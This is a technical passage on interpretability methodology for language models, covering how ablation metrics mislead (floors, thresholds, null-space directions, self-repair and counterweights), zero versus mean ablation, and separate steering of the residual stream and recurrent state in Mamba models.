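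Removing either of two very different components can also produce the same failure if the test needs both. For this reason, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* that a drop on a standard benchmark cannot show which function an ablation removed. They gave larger models from the same two families a context followed by a question, but kept only one kind of memory of the context. With only the attention memory, the models kept 64% to 98% of their accuracy at looking up items in the context, but followed an instruction about which language to answer in only about 1% of the time. With only the recurrent memory, they could not look up any items, but kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy at following the language instruction. In either case, the models would fail a benchmark that required both abilities.

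Afendulev and colleagues acknowledge that part of each collapse could come from the unnatural combination of one full memory and one empty one. However, there is independent evidence that lookup depends on attention. Michalak and Abreu (2025) found in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* that removing attention from three other hybrid models cut retrieval accuracy to zero.

MMLU itself may also depend on lookup. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (2025) reports that as layers were pruned from a model, its MMLU score stayed stable while its scores on tests of factual knowledge declined. The MMLU score then fell sharply when one critical layer was removed. The paper concludes that, in the models tested, MMLU mostly measures retrieval from the prompt. If this holds for Falcon-H1, the model without attention could have failed MMLU while retaining much of the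 relevant knowledge.

### What the perplexity gap adds

Perplexity has no floor near these values, and it clearly separates Falcon-H1's paths. It rose 53-fold without the state-space path and 3.2-fold without attention. Because perplexity is the exponential of the loss, these ratios somewhat exaggerate the contrast. The losses rose by 3.96 and 1.15.

This does not make the state-space path the better place to steer. Perplexity here measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text after a path's output is removed, and losing a constant can be as harmful as losing information. In the example at the start of this section, a network whose later layers needed a to be 1 would fail without it, even though swapping a between inputs would still change nothing. Steering also requires moving the output towards a chosen target, whereas removing a path can damage the output in any direction. The result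 depends on the text too, since Lee and colleagues found the recurrent layers more important for books but attention more important for retrieval.

A further problem with the Qwen3.5 figures is that skipping a layer also removes its MLP, and one condition removes 18 layers while the other removes 6. The researchers therefore compared each condition with five random removals of the same number of layers. Removing six random layers gave an average perplexity of 41,154, about 66 times the figure for removing the six attention layers, which might suggest that attention is unusually dispensable.

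But one of the five random draws included the model's first layer and gave 204,370. The other four averaged about 350, below the 625 for attention, so that single draw produced the 66-fold gap, and the comparison reverses without it. The first layer uses linear attention, so it is always among the 18 layers that the linear-attention condition removes, and some of the damage in that condition may come from the layer's position rather than its type. Borobia and colleagues give no random control for perplexity in Falcon-H1, where removing the first state-space path also does more damage than any other single removal.

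They are cautious about how far the results extend, because both models have fewer than a billion parameters, the prompts were short compared with what the models can handle, and nobody retrained the models after the removals. They also advise against comparing effect sizes between the two models, because the ablations differ.

### Scores with a threshold

Accuracy depends only on whether the model's margin m, the logit of the correct answer minus the highest logit among the other answers, is above zero. An ablation that lowers the margin by δ therefore changes the score only on inputs where m was between 0 and δ.

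If the margin is 4 on every input, an ablation that lowers it by 0.1 and another that lowers it by 3.9 both leave accuracy at 100%. In this case, accuracy doesn't distinguish a component with a large effect from one with almost none. If two components each add 3 to the margin, removing either one leaves accuracy unchanged, but removing both makes every answer wrong.

Yongzhong Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, found large changes in margin even when accuracy stayed nearly constant. He tested three language models that use about a billion parameters per token (Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B) on four tasks. For each task, he selected attention heads by the positions they attend to, replaced their outputs with averages, and measured both accuracy and the margin, which is a difference between logits.

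In one task, the model must complete a sentence with a plausible end date. After "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", any two-digit number above 32 is right. OLMo was right on 99.6% of these prompts. Ablating five heads reduced the gap between the average logits of valid and invalid years by 1.98, from about 5.0, but lowered accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points.

The other case is OLMoE on sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John. Ablating five heads that attend to the repeated name cut the correct name's lead over the other name from 3.95 to 0.95, but accuracy barely changed, from 58.6% to about 59.2%. Here too, the readouts involve different rivals, since the lead compares only the two names, while accuracy requires the correct name to beat every token in the vocabulary. The intact model already preferred the correct name to the other name on 99.6% of prompts,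 so most of its errors came from words that were not names. The heads strongly affected the comparison between the two names, but that comparison rarely determined whether the model was right.

Yongzhong Xu concludes that accuracy is the wrong primary metric for ablation studies in these models, which is a strong conclusion to draw from two of the twelve combinations of task and model. In eleven of the twelve, ablating some group of heads lowered accuracy by at least 6 points, and in one case by 82. Ablating an important component often lowers accuracy, but unchanged accuracy is weak evidence that a component does little.

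A threshold can also make the combined effect of two ablations differ from the sum of their separate effects. In Pythia, ablating one group of heads raised accuracy on the names task by 7 points, and ablating another lowered it by 33, but ablating both lowered it by 53. The correct name's average lead fell from 4.00 to −0.47, which put the wrong name ahead. A threshold alone could produce a pattern like this, but so could a change in other heads' output after the first group was removed.

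### Directions that a readout ignores

Two components can differ in directions that have no effect on a readout. For a linear readout w·h, these are the directions v for which w·v = 0, and together they form the readout's null space.

Neuroscientists have used this idea to explain how the brain prepares a movement without making it. Neurons in a monkey's motor cortex become active while the animal waits for a cue to move its arm, yet its arm muscles stay still. Kaufman and colleagues (2014) proposed that this activity lies in the null space. If two neurons drive a muscle with equal weights, one can fire ten more spikes per second while the other fires ten fewer, and the muscle's total input does not change. An older explanation is that the activity is a weaker version of the movement command, too weak to drive the muscles.

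Lebedev's commentary *Cortical activity in the null space* (2017) describes a test that used the model X = WN, where N is neural activity and X is muscle activity. Researchers fitted the weights W to data from the movement itself, then applied them to neural activity from the waiting period. The predicted muscle activity was very small, so most of the neural activity during the waiting period lay in directions to which W gave almost no weight.

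Lebedev raises two objections. First, Georgopoulos and colleagues had earlier applied a similar weighted sum during a waiting period and found that it already pointed toward the coming reach. Their monkeys could move their eyes freely, while Kaufman's had to look at a central point. Gaze direction affects these neurons, so either result could partly reflect where the animals were looking. Second, regression weights describe correlations and need not match the real connections to the muscles. This second objection also applies to a decoder that a researcher fits to a model's internal states, but not to a language model's final matrix, which produces the logits.

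The null-space account may not hold throughout the brain either. In *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement*, Darlington and Lisberger (2020) found that preparatory changes in firing in a region that controls smooth eye movements did predict the movement. They propose that this region sets how strongly the eyes respond to visual motion, so its activity could change before a movement without triggering one.

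Activity in a null space can still affect later output. Lara and colleagues (2018), in *Conservation of preparatory neural events in monkey motor cortex*, found that reaches in a given direction followed a similar preparatory state whether the monkey moved on a cue, on its own initiative or almost automatically. This fits the hypothesis that preparation puts the network into the right starting state, from which its own dynamics generate the command.

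Suppose a system has three numbers, p, q and r. Its output is q, and at each step q takes the previous value of p, while r affects neither p nor q. Editing p or r leaves the current output unchanged, but editing p changes the next one. More generally, if the output is w·h and the state h becomes Ah at each step, an edit in direction v changes the output k steps later when w·Aᵏv is not zero. In a transformer, the later steps are the remaining layers and, through attention, the processing of later tokens. An ablation that leaves the next token's logits unchanged can therefore change a later token.

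Null-space activity can still have an effect after the last layer, because the model rescales the residual stream before applying the final matrix. In GPT-2, that matrix maps the residual stream's 768 dimensions to 50,257 token scores (logits). *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) reports that the matrix maps about a dozen directions to almost zero, and that some neurons with large outputs write almost exclusively into those directions. These outputs barely affect the logits directly, but they lengthen the residual stream vector, and the rescaling divides by a measure of that length.

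For example, suppose the top token's logit lead over the runner-up is 4 times the useful part of the vector divided by the vector's length. With a useful part of 3 and nothing in the null space, the lead is 4 × 3/3 = 4. Adding a component of length 4 in a perpendicular null direction raises the vector's length from 3 to 5, so the lead drops to 4 × 3/5 = 2.4. Between these two tokens, the top one's probability falls from 98% to 92%, but accuracy does not change, and neither does a direct attribution that holds the rescaling fixed.

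Not everything in the null space works this way. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examined features that an automatic method had extracted from the internal states of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Ablating some of the features aligned with the null space changed how evenly the model spread its probability over tokens, which the paper attributes to the rescaling. Ablating others had a negligible effect. The two kinds of feature would look alike if measured only by their direct weight on the logits.

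A weight near zero can also matter more than its size suggests. Weilun Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, changed the final internal state of ten language models along the 5% of directions that the last matrix amplifies least. These changes moved the logits less than random changes of equal length did, as expected, but on average they changed the predicted probabilities several times as much.

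The two measures weight tokens differently. The vector δℓ contains each logit's change minus the average change over the vocabulary. D = ‖δℓ‖² measures how far the logits move and counts every token equally. For small changes, the effect on the prediction is approximately F = ½Var_p(δℓ), half the variance of the changes with each token weighted by its probability p.

If a model assigns "Paris" and "Rome" a probability of one half each, raising one logit by ε and lowering the other by ε gives D = 2ε² and F = ε²/2. The same edit to two tokens with almost no probability gives the same D but an F close to zero. The weakly amplified directions accounted for a large share of the difference between the model's two leading candidates.

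The average also hides variation between documents. The total change in prediction was larger than the change caused by the random changes in only 47% to 68% of documents, depending on the model, and a tenth of the documents accounted for most of the extra loss.

### Choosing the metric

Yongzhong Xu recommends reporting accuracy together with the logit difference and, ideally, a measure of change in the whole output distribution. A common measure of that change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if every token keeps its probability. It detects any change in the next-token prediction but not the direction of the change, so two ablations with equal divergences may raise the probabilities of different tokens. It may also be only weakly related to benchmark performance. Borobia and colleagues calculated a version of it from the internal states of Falcon-H1 and found almost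 no correlation with how much removing each component lowered MMLU and ARC-Challenge scores (r = −0.005).

A researcher can also measure smaller units. On a task in which OLMo had to recall which of two people lives in which city, ablating five heads together lowered accuracy by 27 points. When each head was ablated alone, accuracy fell by 6, 10 and 17 points for three of them, rose by 13 for one, and barely changed for the other.

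Each additional metric or unit also gives researchers another chance to find the result they hoped for. If two components are equal and a researcher compares them on five independent metrics, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of finding at least one false difference is 23%. A researcher who hopes for a tie can instead report whichever score is closest to its floor. Borobia and colleagues published MMLU, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and perplexity results for the Falcon-H1 experiment. The first two would support a claim that the two paths are equivalent, while the last two would contradict it.

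Yongzhong Xu also worries that trying several ways of selecting heads until one yields a large effect is a "fishing expedition", so he compares the selected heads with ten random sets from the same layers. For OLMoE on the names task, the best group lowered accuracy by 18 points, compared with an average of 0.5 for random heads. But a floor can weaken this control too. On a task of continuing sequences such as the days of the week, the selected heads lowered OLMo's accuracy from 80.5% to zero, and random heads lowered it by 57.5 points on average. Because accuracy cannot fall below zero, the selected heads' effect could not have exceeded 1.4 times the random average, however specific they were.

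Comparing with random heads also doesn't correct for a metric that the researcher picked after seeing the results. It is safer to choose the metrics, and the largest difference that will still count as equal, before running the ablation. If a difference appears only after the researcher changes the metric, they can test it again with the new metric on inputs that weren't used to choose that metric.

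## Components that respond when another is removed

Suppose a network's output is the larger of two signals, y = max(a, b), and both signals equal 1. Setting either signal to zero leaves y at 1, because the other is still 1. Both components affect the output, since setting both signals to zero lowers y to 0 and raising either signal to 3 raises y to 3, but removing one component at a time makes each look disconnected from the output.

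This is redundancy, because b is the same whether or not a is present. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, describe a similar example in which two identical circuits run in parallel and either one is enough to produce the answer. They doubt that training would favour perfect duplicates, but think redundancy is more likely when researchers study only a narrow part of what a model does.

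In compensation, unlike redundancy, the second component's signal changes when a researcher removes the first. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, use a toy model with y = x + f to show two ways this can happen. In erasure, f = −x, so the second component always cancels the first. In self-repair, f is 0 when x has its normal value and otherwise supplies the missing signal. The table compares these with redundancy for a normal value of x = 1.

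| Relation | Second signal at x = 1, 0.5 and 0 | Output at x = 1, 0.5 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy, y = max(x, b) | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Self-repair by a switch, y = x + f | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 1.5, 1 |
| Erasure, y = x + f | −1, −0.5, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A researcher who compares only the intact model's output with the output after full removal sees no change in any row. Recording the second signal identifies redundancy, where the signal stays at 1. The signal rises by 1 under both self-repair and erasure, but its value in the intact model distinguishes them, since it starts at 0 under self-repair and at −1 under erasure. Its halfway value also shows whether it rises all at once or in proportion to the loss.

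### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues found compensation in GPT-2 small while looking for the heads that supply the right name in sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John. Three heads, which they called name movers, attend to the right name and copy it to the output. When the researchers replaced the outputs of all three with averages, they were surprised that the right name's lead over the other name, normally 3.56 logits, fell by only 5%.

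They then measured how strongly each remaining head directly affected the logits, and called the eight most influential heads backup name movers. In the intact model, four of the eight already behaved much like name movers. Two others attended equally to both names and copied both, and the last two mostly copied the repeated name, which is the wrong answer.

Two other heads, the negative name movers, lower the right name's score. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads limit the model's loss when its prediction is wrong. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) note that removing the name movers also weakens the negative heads. The 5% figure can therefore combine extra support from some heads with reduced opposition from others.

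McGrath and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of one whole attention or MLP layer with its value on other prompts, then measured how much every later layer's direct effect on the top answer's logit changed. In their examples, when they did this to one attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more. They called this the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less.

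For removals in the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The share from each depended on the depth of the removal. When the researchers removed attention layer 23 of 32, almost all of the apparent repair came from MLP layers lowering the answer's logit less than before.

Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-2 learned to compensate for missing components because it was trained with dropout, which randomly turns off parts of a network at each training step. But Chinchilla was trained without dropout and also self-repairs, so self-repair does not require it, although dropout may still contribute in GPT-2.

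Both studies used narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads from several families of models while the models processed ordinary text. They measured

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit, and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. A head that directly adds 0.2 and gets no repair would have the same ablation score, although its direct contribution is less than half as large.

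On average, the removal of many heads in later layers was partly repaired in this sense. But the amount of repair varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes removing a head that supported the correct token raised that token's logit. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

Part of the observed repair came from the final rescaling rather than from another component. Removing a head usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, so the rescaling leaves everything else larger. Suppose the correct logit is 10, the head directly supplies 0.5 of it, and removing the head raises the scale of everything left by 2%. The logit becomes 1.02 × (10 − 0.5) = 9.69. It falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, and the difference of 0.19 counts as self-repair.

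Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat the figure as rough. To obtain it, they had to limit each token's percentage to between 0 and 100, because the raw ratios were often extreme.

Another part of the compensation came from neurons in the last MLP layer that lower the correct token's logit in the intact model and lower it less after an attention head is removed. If a head adds x and a later neuron responds with −0.7x, removing the head changes the logit by only 0.3x. In Llama-7B, the most helpful neuron on a given token often made up for at least 10% of the removed head's direct effect. The helpful neurons differed between prompts, so they are hard to use as a general explanation. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens studied. Many other neurons also changed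 slightly, but their effects largely cancelled out.

### An ablation as a dose

These studies mostly compared an intact model with one missing a component, so they had only two points on what might be a curve. Ahmad and colleagues instead varied the strength of a component's signal in steps. They argue that later components already oppose the signal in the intact model, in proportion to its strength, and that ablating the component only removes this opposition.

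In their main experiment, the researchers asked four instruction-tuned models whether a statement was true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. For example, "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" might be paired with "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". The readout is the average logit of the words for the right verdict minus the average logit of the words for the wrong one. The researchers kept only the pairs in which the model judged both statements correctly, leaving 478 to 598 pairs per model.

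The components in this experiment are smaller than heads or layers. Each is a fixed direction in the residual stream multiplied by an activation that depends on the input, and most are single MLP neurons. In each model, the researchers identified a "core" of one or two neurons that account for much of the verdict.

To define a dose, let a be a core neuron's activation on a statement and a′ its activation on the partner. The midpoint is m = (a + a′)/2 and the contrast is Δ = a′ − a. A dose of λ sets the activation to

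m − λΔ/2

If a is 6 and a′ is 2, then m is 4 and Δ is −4. A dose of 1 leaves the activation at 6. A dose of 0 sets it to 4, which favours neither verdict, and a dose of −1 sets it to 2, the partner's value.

The researchers then measured what a later direction, r, contributes at each dose. This takes a second intervention nested inside the first:

1. Run the statement with the core at dose λ and record the readout.
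2. Run the partner with its core at the mirror-image value, m + λΔ/2, and record the activation of r.
3. Run the statement again with the core still at dose λ, but give r the activation from the partner's run.
4. Subtract the new readout from the original one. The result, E, is positive if r was supporting the right verdict and negative if it was opposing it.

At dose 0 the core has the same value in both runs, so any difference in r's activation must come from information that reaches r by another route.

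Ahmad and colleagues propose that E follows a straight line:

E(λ) = own + gain × λ

The intercept, "own", is what r contributes using information from other routes. The gain measures how strongly r responds to the core's signal and in which direction. r is called a counterweight if its gain is negative and a relay if it is positive.

Take an invented direction with own = 0.5 and gain = −1.5, and the core neuron from the example above:

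| Dose | Core activation | Contribution from other routes | Contribution driven by the core | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1.0 |
| 0 | 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

In the intact model, r lowers the readout by 1. Once the core is neutral, r raises it by 0.5. If the law holds, r follows the same rule at every dose, and the supporting 0.5 was already present in the intact model, where a larger opposing term outweighed it. A researcher who saw only these two results might instead conclude that r had taken over part of the core's job.

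A dose of 0.5 can test this. The line predicts E = −0.25, but a direction that switched on only after the core's signal was completely gone would still give −1.

### How well the line fits

The table gives results for the four models. The core's share is the fraction of the total effect on the verdict that disappears when the researchers set the core to dose −1. That dose reverses the core's signal, so only removing the signal would probably cause a smaller loss. The next three columns count the later directions tested. Held-out R² is the share of the variation at new doses that the line predicted. The last column gives the rank correlation between the size of the gain and a measure calculated from the model's weights.

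| Model | Core's share | Counterweights | Relays | No reliable gain | Held-out R² | Correlation with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 52.7% | 18 | 0 | 2 | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 53.9% | 14 | 3 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.9% | 9 | 5 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Mistral-7B | 56.6% | 11 | 8 | 4 | 0.65 | 0.73 |

Ahmad and colleagues count 68 of the 81 directions as following the law, 52 of them counterweights and 16 relays. A direction qualifies if its gain differs reliably from zero, even if a straight line describes its response poorly. The evidence for the line comes from a separate test, in which the researchers fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and froze it before running the experiment at 0.5 and −0.5. The predictions missed by a median of 9% of each direction's range.

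The law needed separate intercepts for true and false statements. With a single intercept, its predictions for Mistral were worse than each direction's average.

Because the new doses lie between the fitted ones, any smooth curve should predict them fairly well. Interpolating between neighbouring measurements gave about a quarter of the straight line's misfit, and a quadratic curve gave about a sixth, so the true responses bend slightly. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not favour a straight line over other smooth curves. They claim the law only for doses between −1 and 1 because the responses level off beyond −1.

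The fits also use averages over hundreds of statement pairs. If r switched abruptly on every pair, but at thresholds spread evenly between doses of 1 and −1, its average response would still be a straight line. Showing that r responds gradually on a single statement would require the curve for each pair.

The measure in the last column compares the direction the core writes to the residual stream with the directions r reads from it. It uses only the trained weights, so a strong match exists before any ablation. The match does not show whether r is a counterweight or a relay. It also correlates about as strongly with r's contribution in the intact model as with r's gain, so it may identify directions that matter to the verdict in general. The weights alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations, because a component that switched on only after damage would also need some connection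 to the core.

Ahmad and colleagues chose to test directions whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true", "false" or "wrong", so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays describes this selection, not the models as a whole. Reliable gains can also be tiny. All 18 reliable directions in Llama are counterweights, but their largest gain is about 0.03, less than 1% of the model's average margin of 3.9.

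The main experiment covers one task and reads the answer at one token, so Ahmad and colleagues also tested the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small. With two name movers as the core, seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach followed the law, all with negative gains. Five of them were backup name movers. The gain with the largest magnitude, −0.89, belonged to a negative name mover and was seven times the size of the next.

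One of the exceptions, the other negative name mover, had a curved response. When the researchers controlled the first negative name mover together with the core, the response became nearly straight, which suggests that the curvature came from the interaction between the two heads. The GPT-2 result is less secure than the main one because leaving the intact model out of the fit removed two heads from the list and added one that the intervention could not have affected.

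### Opposition already present, or recruitment after damage

Which explanation is correct affects what we can learn about steering from an ablation. Suppose component A adds 1 to the output. In one network, a counterweight component always subtracts 0.7 times A's signal. In another, a backup component adds nothing unless A is removed, in which case it adds 0.7.

| Edit to A | Change in output with the counterweight | Change in output with the backup |
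|---|---|---|
| Remove it | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Double it | +0.3 | +1 |
| Double it, holding the other component fixed | +1 | +1 |

Removing A has the same effect in both networks. In the network with the counterweight, that effect is also a good guide to how much steering through A would change the output, because the counterweight's opposition grows with A's signal. But in the network with the backup, it understates how much a stronger signal from A could change the output.

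A negative contribution before any ablation is the most direct evidence that a component already opposed the right verdict. In the intact Gemma model, one neuron that promotes the word "wrong" contributes −1.42 on true statements and −0.72 on false ones. At dose −1, it contributes 0.47 and 0.61. The strongest counterweight in Qwen contributes about −2.9 on each kind of statement in the intact model and −0.5 at dose −1. It still opposes the right verdict at that dose, but less strongly, so "backup" would be a poor name for it.

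The final rescaling cannot explain these changes, because a positive scaling factor cannot turn a negative contribution into a positive one. Ahmad and colleagues also found that rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the response in the three neurons they checked. Rushing and Nanda's larger estimate is consistent with this finding, because a deletion tends to shorten the residual stream and swapping an activation does not necessarily do so.

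A contribution near zero in the intact model is harder to interpret. A direction with own = 1 and gain = −1 contributes 0 at dose 1 and 1 at dose 0. It responds to the core at every dose, but it can look like an inactive backup because its own contribution and the core's influence cancel at dose 1. A direction with a negative gain can also support the right verdict in the intact model. One direction in Mistral has a gain of −0.083, which makes it a counterweight by Ahmad and colleagues' definition, but its intercept of 0.302 outweighs the gain. A negative gain means only that the part of the contribution driven by the core opposes the core.

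Intermediate doses can show whether a component responds gradually or switches on, subject to the problem with averages. Another test would be to strengthen the core, using doses above 1, which Ahmad and colleagues did not run. A counterweight should oppose the stronger core more, while a backup that responds only to a loss should do nothing.

In a related experiment, Rushing and Nanda scaled a head's output and added it back into the residual stream that the same head reads. In some heads, the direct effect fell in proportion to the amount added. This shows that a component can respond gradually to a stronger signal even when no component has been removed, although the signal here was the head's own output.

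They also offer the best argument for recruitment. They hypothesize that several heads can perform a task such as copying a name, and that the first to do so leaves a signal that the task is finished. If that head is removed, the signal is missing and a later head performs the task. When they gave the backup name movers the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began to copy names.

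But a "finished" signal could also weaken gradually, and the later heads would then have negative gains and follow the dose law. Recruitment of this kind can be the same mechanism as a standing response to another head's output. Their predictions differ only if the later head does not respond to the signal until it falls below a threshold.

The dose experiments do not rule out such thresholds elsewhere in the models. Ahmad and colleagues say their results leave open the possibility that a component has almost no connection to the core in normal operation and activates only after an ablation. They also did not test whether the attention layers that grew more influential in Chinchilla follow the law. For the directions they examined, the results favour opposition that was already present before the ablation, but do not establish that all self-repair works this way.

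### Zero against mean ablation

If an ablation is a dose, the replacement value determines its size. Solving the earlier formula for the dose that corresponds to a replacement value v gives

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

For the core neuron with activations of 6 and 2, zero ablation is a dose of −2 on the first statement, which goes further than giving the neuron its value from the partner statement. On the partner statement, Δ has the opposite sign, so zero ablation is a dose of 2 and strengthens the neuron's usual signal instead of removing it.

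Mean ablation replaces a neuron's output with its average activation over a reference set, so the dose depends on that set. If the average is 4, the dose is 0 on both statements. If the average is 5, the doses are 0.5 and −0.5. For another pair, with activations of 4.5 and 3.5, an average of 5 gives doses of 2 and −2. Replacing the output with 5 is therefore mild for the first pair but outside the normal range for the second.

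This affects comparisons between components even when the researcher treats them identically. Ahmad and colleagues calculated the doses that mean ablation gives to two of GPT-2's name movers. The median dose was close to zero for both heads, but the dose fell outside −1 to 1 on 40% of pairs for one head and 8% for the other. Equal scores for the two heads would therefore come from different distributions of doses.

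The replacement value can determine which component appears to matter. In an informal 2026 experiment, an independent researcher studied a feature in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B that activated when a word appeared for the second time. The researcher ablated the attention heads in that layer one at a time and measured how the feature's activity changed.

| Head | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
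| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

Zero ablation makes head 3 look like the main source of the feature. Under mean ablation, removing any one head doesn't noticeably lower the feature's activity, and the largest change comes from removing head 2, which seemed irrelevant under zero ablation. These results come from a single run on one layer, without resample ablation, so the exact effect sizes may not replicate.

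The mean ablation could have missed a real link to head 3. The researcher took the average over the test sequences, all of which contained a repeated word. If head 3 signals that a word has occurred before, replacing its output with that average could preserve part of the signal instead of removing it. Zero ablation, however, may have disrupted the model in a way that had nothing to do with repeated words.

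Wang and colleagues avoided this problem in GPT-2. Their test sentences all repeat a name, so an average over them would have kept the information that a name occurs twice. Instead, they averaged over sentences with three different names, using the same templates to preserve the grammar. For the Gemma feature, averaging over similar sequences without repetitions would test head 3 better.

Biologists have also found that how they disable a part can determine whether its loss has a visible effect. In 2015 Rossi and colleagues compared zebrafish with mutations in egfl7, a gene active in blood vessels, with fish in which a knockdown blocked production of the gene's protein. The knockdown caused severe blood vessel defects, while the mutants had no obvious defects. Several other genes were more active in the mutants but not in the knockdown fish, and supplying some of these genes to knockdown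 fish relieved the defects. The knockdown also did less harm to mutants than to their normal siblings, which is evidence that it wasn't simply damaging something else. This is recruitment in the full sense, because the mutation changes how active the other genes are. An ablated language model keeps the same weights, so its later components can only apply their existing rules to a different input.

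## Steering the residual stream and the recurrent state separately

A steering edit also works only through the way later components already process their inputs, so it may succeed in one part of a model and fail in another, even if both parts contain the same concept. Mamba language models allow a direct comparison because each has two internal stores, the residual stream and the recurrent state, that a researcher can edit separately. In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, Wang and Reid (2026) read and edited each store alone, then both together.

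Like a transformer, a Mamba model has a residual stream, with one vector for each token position. But it has no attention heads to fetch information from earlier positions. Instead, each of its layers, called blocks, keeps a recurrent state, an array of numbers that the block updates at every token and carries forward. For one block, the update is

sₜ = Aₜsₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

yₜ = Cₜsₜ + Dₜxₜ

Here xₜ is the block's input at token t, sₜ is its state, and yₜ is the output, which the block processes further and adds to the residual stream. Aₜ sets how much of the old state carries over, Bₜ sets how the new token enters the state, and Cₜ sets which part of the state reaches the output. Dₜ sends some of the input straight to the output.

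The residual stream and the recurrent state can therefore hold different information at once. Suppose the state is (5, 2), Aₜ keeps both numbers, and the new tokens add nothing. If Cₜ selects only the second number at this token, the state contributes 2 to the output, and the 5 has no effect on it. If Cₜ selects the first number at the next token, the state contributes 5. Information can stay in the state for many tokens without appearing in the residual stream.

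### One lens for both stores

Wang and Reid looked for concepts in each store using the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced for transformers in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens is meant to find information that, as *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) describes it, a model does not output but could output if asked. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives showing how fast each number in one vector changes as each number in another changes. For the residual stream, the method has three steps.

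1. Run the model on a prompt and add up the final block's residual vectors over the token positions to get a total, Z. Calculate the derivatives of Z with respect to h, the residual vector at an earlier block and position.
2. Average these tables over positions and over 1,000 prompts of ordinary text. The result is one matrix per block, J_h.
3. To read a new vector h, multiply it by J_h, then apply the model's own final normalisation and the matrix that produces token scores. The tokens with the highest scores are the concepts that the lens reads in h.

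Replacing h with the recurrent state s gives a second matrix, J_s. The transformed vectors are

r_h = J_h h and r_s = J_s s

Although h and s differ in size, both transformed vectors use the coordinates of the final residual stream, of which Mamba-2 has 2,560. A researcher can decode either vector alone or add them. Wang and Reid's normalised joint readout first scales each vector to length 1, so that the longer one does not dominate:

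r_joint = r_h/‖r_h‖ + r_s/‖r_s‖

The lens needs no training on labelled concepts, but it describes an average response that may not fit a particular prompt. In Mamba-2's residual stream, the derivatives at single positions in different texts had an average cosine similarity of 0.03 at the first layer, rising to 0.54 near the last layer.

The same averaged derivatives also give a steering direction for each token, expressed as a vector in the store's own coordinates. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) shows that, for small edits, adding this vector raises the token's score faster on average than adding any other vector of the same length. Unlike reading, which depends on how much of this direction the store already contains, steering depends on the effect of adding more.

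Information can therefore be readable, meaning that a decoder can recover it, without being steerable. Neither property shows that the model normally uses the information. The model does so only if its later computation depends on that information when nothing has been edited.

### What adding the two readouts gains and loses

The recovery tests use prompts with a known intermediate concept. For example, "The US state where the Space Needle is located shares its northern border with" should lead to "Canada", and the concept to recover is "Seattle", which the prompt never names. The score depends on the concept's best rank among all tokens at any block. Ranking first earns 1, ranking tenth earns about 0.5, and ranking below 100 earns nothing. For Mamba-2, Wang and Reid report:

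| Type of prompt | Residual stream | Recurrent state | Normalised joint readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multihop questions | .475 | .557 | .679 |
| Multilingual | .362 | .615 | .647 |
| Order of operations | .460 | .795 | .807 |
| Poetry | .029 | .101 | .114 |
| Association | .058 | .237 | .231 |
| Typo correction | .303 | .706 | .714 |

The recurrent state beats the residual stream on all six types, and the joint readout is best on five. Shuffling the state's coordinates before reading them lowered the joint multihop score to .431, below the score for the residual stream alone, so the joint readout's gain does not come simply from adding more numbers.

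Apart from one positive factor common to all tokens, a token's score in the joint readout is the sum of its scores in the two scaled readouts. These invented scores show how such a sum can help or hurt:

| Case | Token | Residual | State | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different wrong answers | Seattle | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| | Portland | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| | Boston | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| One weak readout | Seattle | 0 | 4 | 4 |
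| | Portland | 2 | 3 | 5 |

In the first case, "Seattle" comes second in each readout but first in the sum, because the readouts rank different wrong answers first. In the second, the state alone ranks "Seattle" first, but the residual stream scores "Portland" highly enough to move "Seattle" to second in the sum. The multihop gain could come from the first pattern. On association prompts, where the residual stream recovers very little, Wang and Reid attribute the small loss to the weaker readout diluting the state.

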